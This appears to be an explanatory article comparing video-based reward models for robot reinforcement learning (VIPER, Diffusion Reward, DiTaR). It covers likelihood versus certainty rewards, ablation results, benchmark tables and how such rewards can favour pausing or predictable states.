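In Breakout, coarse codes can lose the ball, and finer codes only partly help. VIPER used 256 codes per frame for Atari and 64 for DeepMind Control, but if the ball affects one or two of the 256, the rest still dominate the summed log-likelihood. The likelihood can still pick out the ball, since it was low around the ball when the researchers mapped it across the frames of a randomly played episode.

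Changes to a video that don't matter to the task can have a large effect on VIPER's reward. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested altered expert videos from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A strong change in lighting shifted the reward by 50%, while playing chunks of the video in the wrong order lowered it by only 9%. On real-robot videos, the figures were 30% and 12%.

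### Rewarding certainty instead of likelihood

*Diffusion Reward* tries to improve on log-likelihood by changing what the video model scores. VIPER asks how probable the next frame was. Diffusion Reward asks how certain the model is about the next frame, given the two frames before it:

certainty = Σ p(x | history) ln p(x | history) = −(entropy of the model's prediction)

The formula averages over every frame x that has nonzero probability under the model, so it doesn't depend on the frame that actually occurred. It equals the average VIPER reward that a perfect copy of the expert would get in the same situation.

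The idea is that a model trained on expert video makes less uncertain predictions when the history looks like the expert's. To check this, the researchers generated several predictions from the same history and measured how much they differed, using a standard visual distance metric. The average distance was 0.017 for expert histories, 0.037 when a quarter of the actions were random and 0.060 when all of them were.

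VIPER's reward was noticeably lower for expert videos that its model hadn't trained on than for the training videos, although the behavior was just as good. An entropy-based reward dropped much less, especially when a diffusion model replaced VIPER's transformer.

Suppose the model is 90% sure of each of a frame's 64 codes, but an object is in a new place, so five codes take values to which the model gave a probability of only 0.001 each. The log-likelihood falls by 34, while the entropy of the prediction stays the same. But the same five codes could also show that the agent has just dropped the object, and the entropy reward would not reflect that either, at least until the drop becomes part of the history.

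The full reward has two more parts:

reward = 0.05 × certainty + 0.95 × novelty bonus + sparse task reward

The novelty bonus comes from random network distillation, and the sparse task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The weights 0.05 and 0.95 don't show how much each part matters, because the parts have different units. The researchers removed the novelty bonus for one task, turning a pen in a robot hand, because it could lead the hand to drop the pen.

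Diffusion Reward beat the best competing method by 38% on seven MetaWorld tasks and by 35% on three Adroit tasks, which use a simulated hand. All the methods received the sparse task reward, but VIPER did worse than an agent given only that reward and a novelty bonus. The researchers suspect that the scale of VIPER's log-likelihood reward varied so much between tasks that it outweighed the bonus. VIPER improved when they standardized the log-likelihood, but it still did worse than Diffusion Reward.

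### How much each part contributes

The 38% and 35% are for the full method, which differs from VIPER in both the video model and the score. To separate their effects, the researchers tested all four combinations on two Adroit tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, with three training runs each. Entropy worked better than log-likelihood with either video model, and the diffusion model worked better than the transformer.

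However, part of entropy's advantage may come from noise. The method estimates entropy from a single random prediction, so the same situation can earn a different reward each time. When the researchers removed this randomness, performance dropped to about the level of log-likelihood with the diffusion model. If certainty itself were responsible for the gain, averaging four predictions should have helped, because it should give a more accurate estimate. Instead, learning stalled partway, although the final results were still satisfactory. The researchers think the noisy reward helps by encouraging exploration.

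The other parts of the reward are essential too. Performance fell sharply when the agent had only the novelty bonus and when it had no novelty bonus. It also fell sharply without the sparse task reward, though less for the door than for the hammer. The researchers think the novelty bonus partly substitutes for the task reward on the door task, because opening the door is both new to the agent and nearly the whole task. These results support using expert video to guide the search for a goal that the task reward defines, but they provide little evidence about whether certainty could define the goal.

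A later comparison was much less favorable. Li and colleagues gave every agent the sparse task reward and the novelty bonus, then added different video rewards, including their own, DiTaR. The table shows the final success rates in percent:

| Video reward | MetaWorld, 12 tasks | ManiSkill, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| VIPER | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| DiTaR | 94.3 | 87.5 |

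Agents trained with VIPER or Diffusion Reward did worse than agents with no video reward. This agrees with the earlier comparison for VIPER but contradicts it for Diffusion Reward. The tasks were different, and all the video rewards shared the same weights, which may have suited some better than others. The developers of a competing method ran the comparison. Still, a reward that can drop from best to worst when the tasks and weights change isn't a dependable measure of success.

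VIPER and Diffusion Reward also did poorly on a real robot. Li and colleagues used each reward to label 150 recorded demonstrations of three tabletop tasks, then trained a policy on the labeled recordings. In 30 trials per method, the robot succeeded five times with VIPER, eight with Diffusion Reward and 25 with DiTaR.

### Whether certainty removes the pull toward predictable states

A reward for certainty doesn't necessarily worsen the preference for predictable states, because its effect depends on the kind of unpredictability. Suppose the expert usually kicks a ball. When the agent chooses whether to kick, the model's uncertainty about the next frame is the same either way, so the entropy reward doesn't penalize the kick. Log-likelihood does, because it depends on which frame actually follows.

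Unlike temporary unpredictability, the lasting unpredictability of the shifting gravel in the yard carries the same penalty under either reward, so an agent rewarded for certainty would still take the concrete path.

For the expert who waits, whether expert likelihood leads the agent to the goal depends on how varied the expert's movements are. The table compares 100-frame episodes. The most likely version of each movement frame always has a probability of 0.3, and the remaining probability is spread over either a few other versions or many.

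| Reward | Never move | Finish the task |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, choosing the likeliest movements | −5.1 | −27.1 |
| Certainty, 4 versions (0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1) | −19.9 | −26.5 |
| Certainty, 71 versions (0.3 and 70 at 0.01) | −19.9 | −71.9 |

Rewarding certainty makes waiting less attractive, since the model can't predict when the expert will start. But the agent can no longer reduce the penalty for moving by choosing the likeliest movements, because the reward depends on everything the expert might do next. The advantage of standing still shrinks from 22 to about 7 with 4 versions, but grows to 52 with 71.

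The experimental results are also mixed. Li and colleagues duplicated frames in 16 expert videos from each of two real-robot datasets, so that the robot paused more often. This raised VIPER's reward by 7.0% on the first dataset and 5.3% on the second, and Diffusion Reward's by 0.9% and 6.8%. Rewarding certainty therefore nearly removed the bonus for pausing on the first dataset but slightly increased it on the second.

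Some of this preference may come from the video model. *RLVR-World* (2025) links likelihood training to repetition when a model predicts several frames ahead. Further training on the accuracy of the predicted video cut the repetition rate from 48.6% to 9.9%.

The model's certainty can also drop as the expert nears the goal. *Diffusion Reward*'s plots for two door tasks show the reward falling in the final stage of the expert's videos, perhaps because the door's movement is hard to predict. An agent rewarded only for certainty would have a reason to stop before that stage, but adding the sparse task reward gives it a reason to continue.

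DiTaR avoids paying for stillness by rewarding improvement. It first computes a score φ between 0 and 1 for how well the recent frames fit the expected movement, then pays the agent for the change in that score over four steps:

reward = φ(now) − φ(four steps ago)

An agent that stands still with a constant score of 0.9 receives no reward, however long it waits. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the sum of the last four scores minus the sum of the first four. When the researchers used φ itself as the reward, agents learned more slowly on several tasks.

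This removes the reward for waiting, but a good fit at the end of the episode still does not guarantee that the cup is on the shelf. Li and colleagues kept the sparse task reward in their simulated experiments and left learning from video alone to future work.
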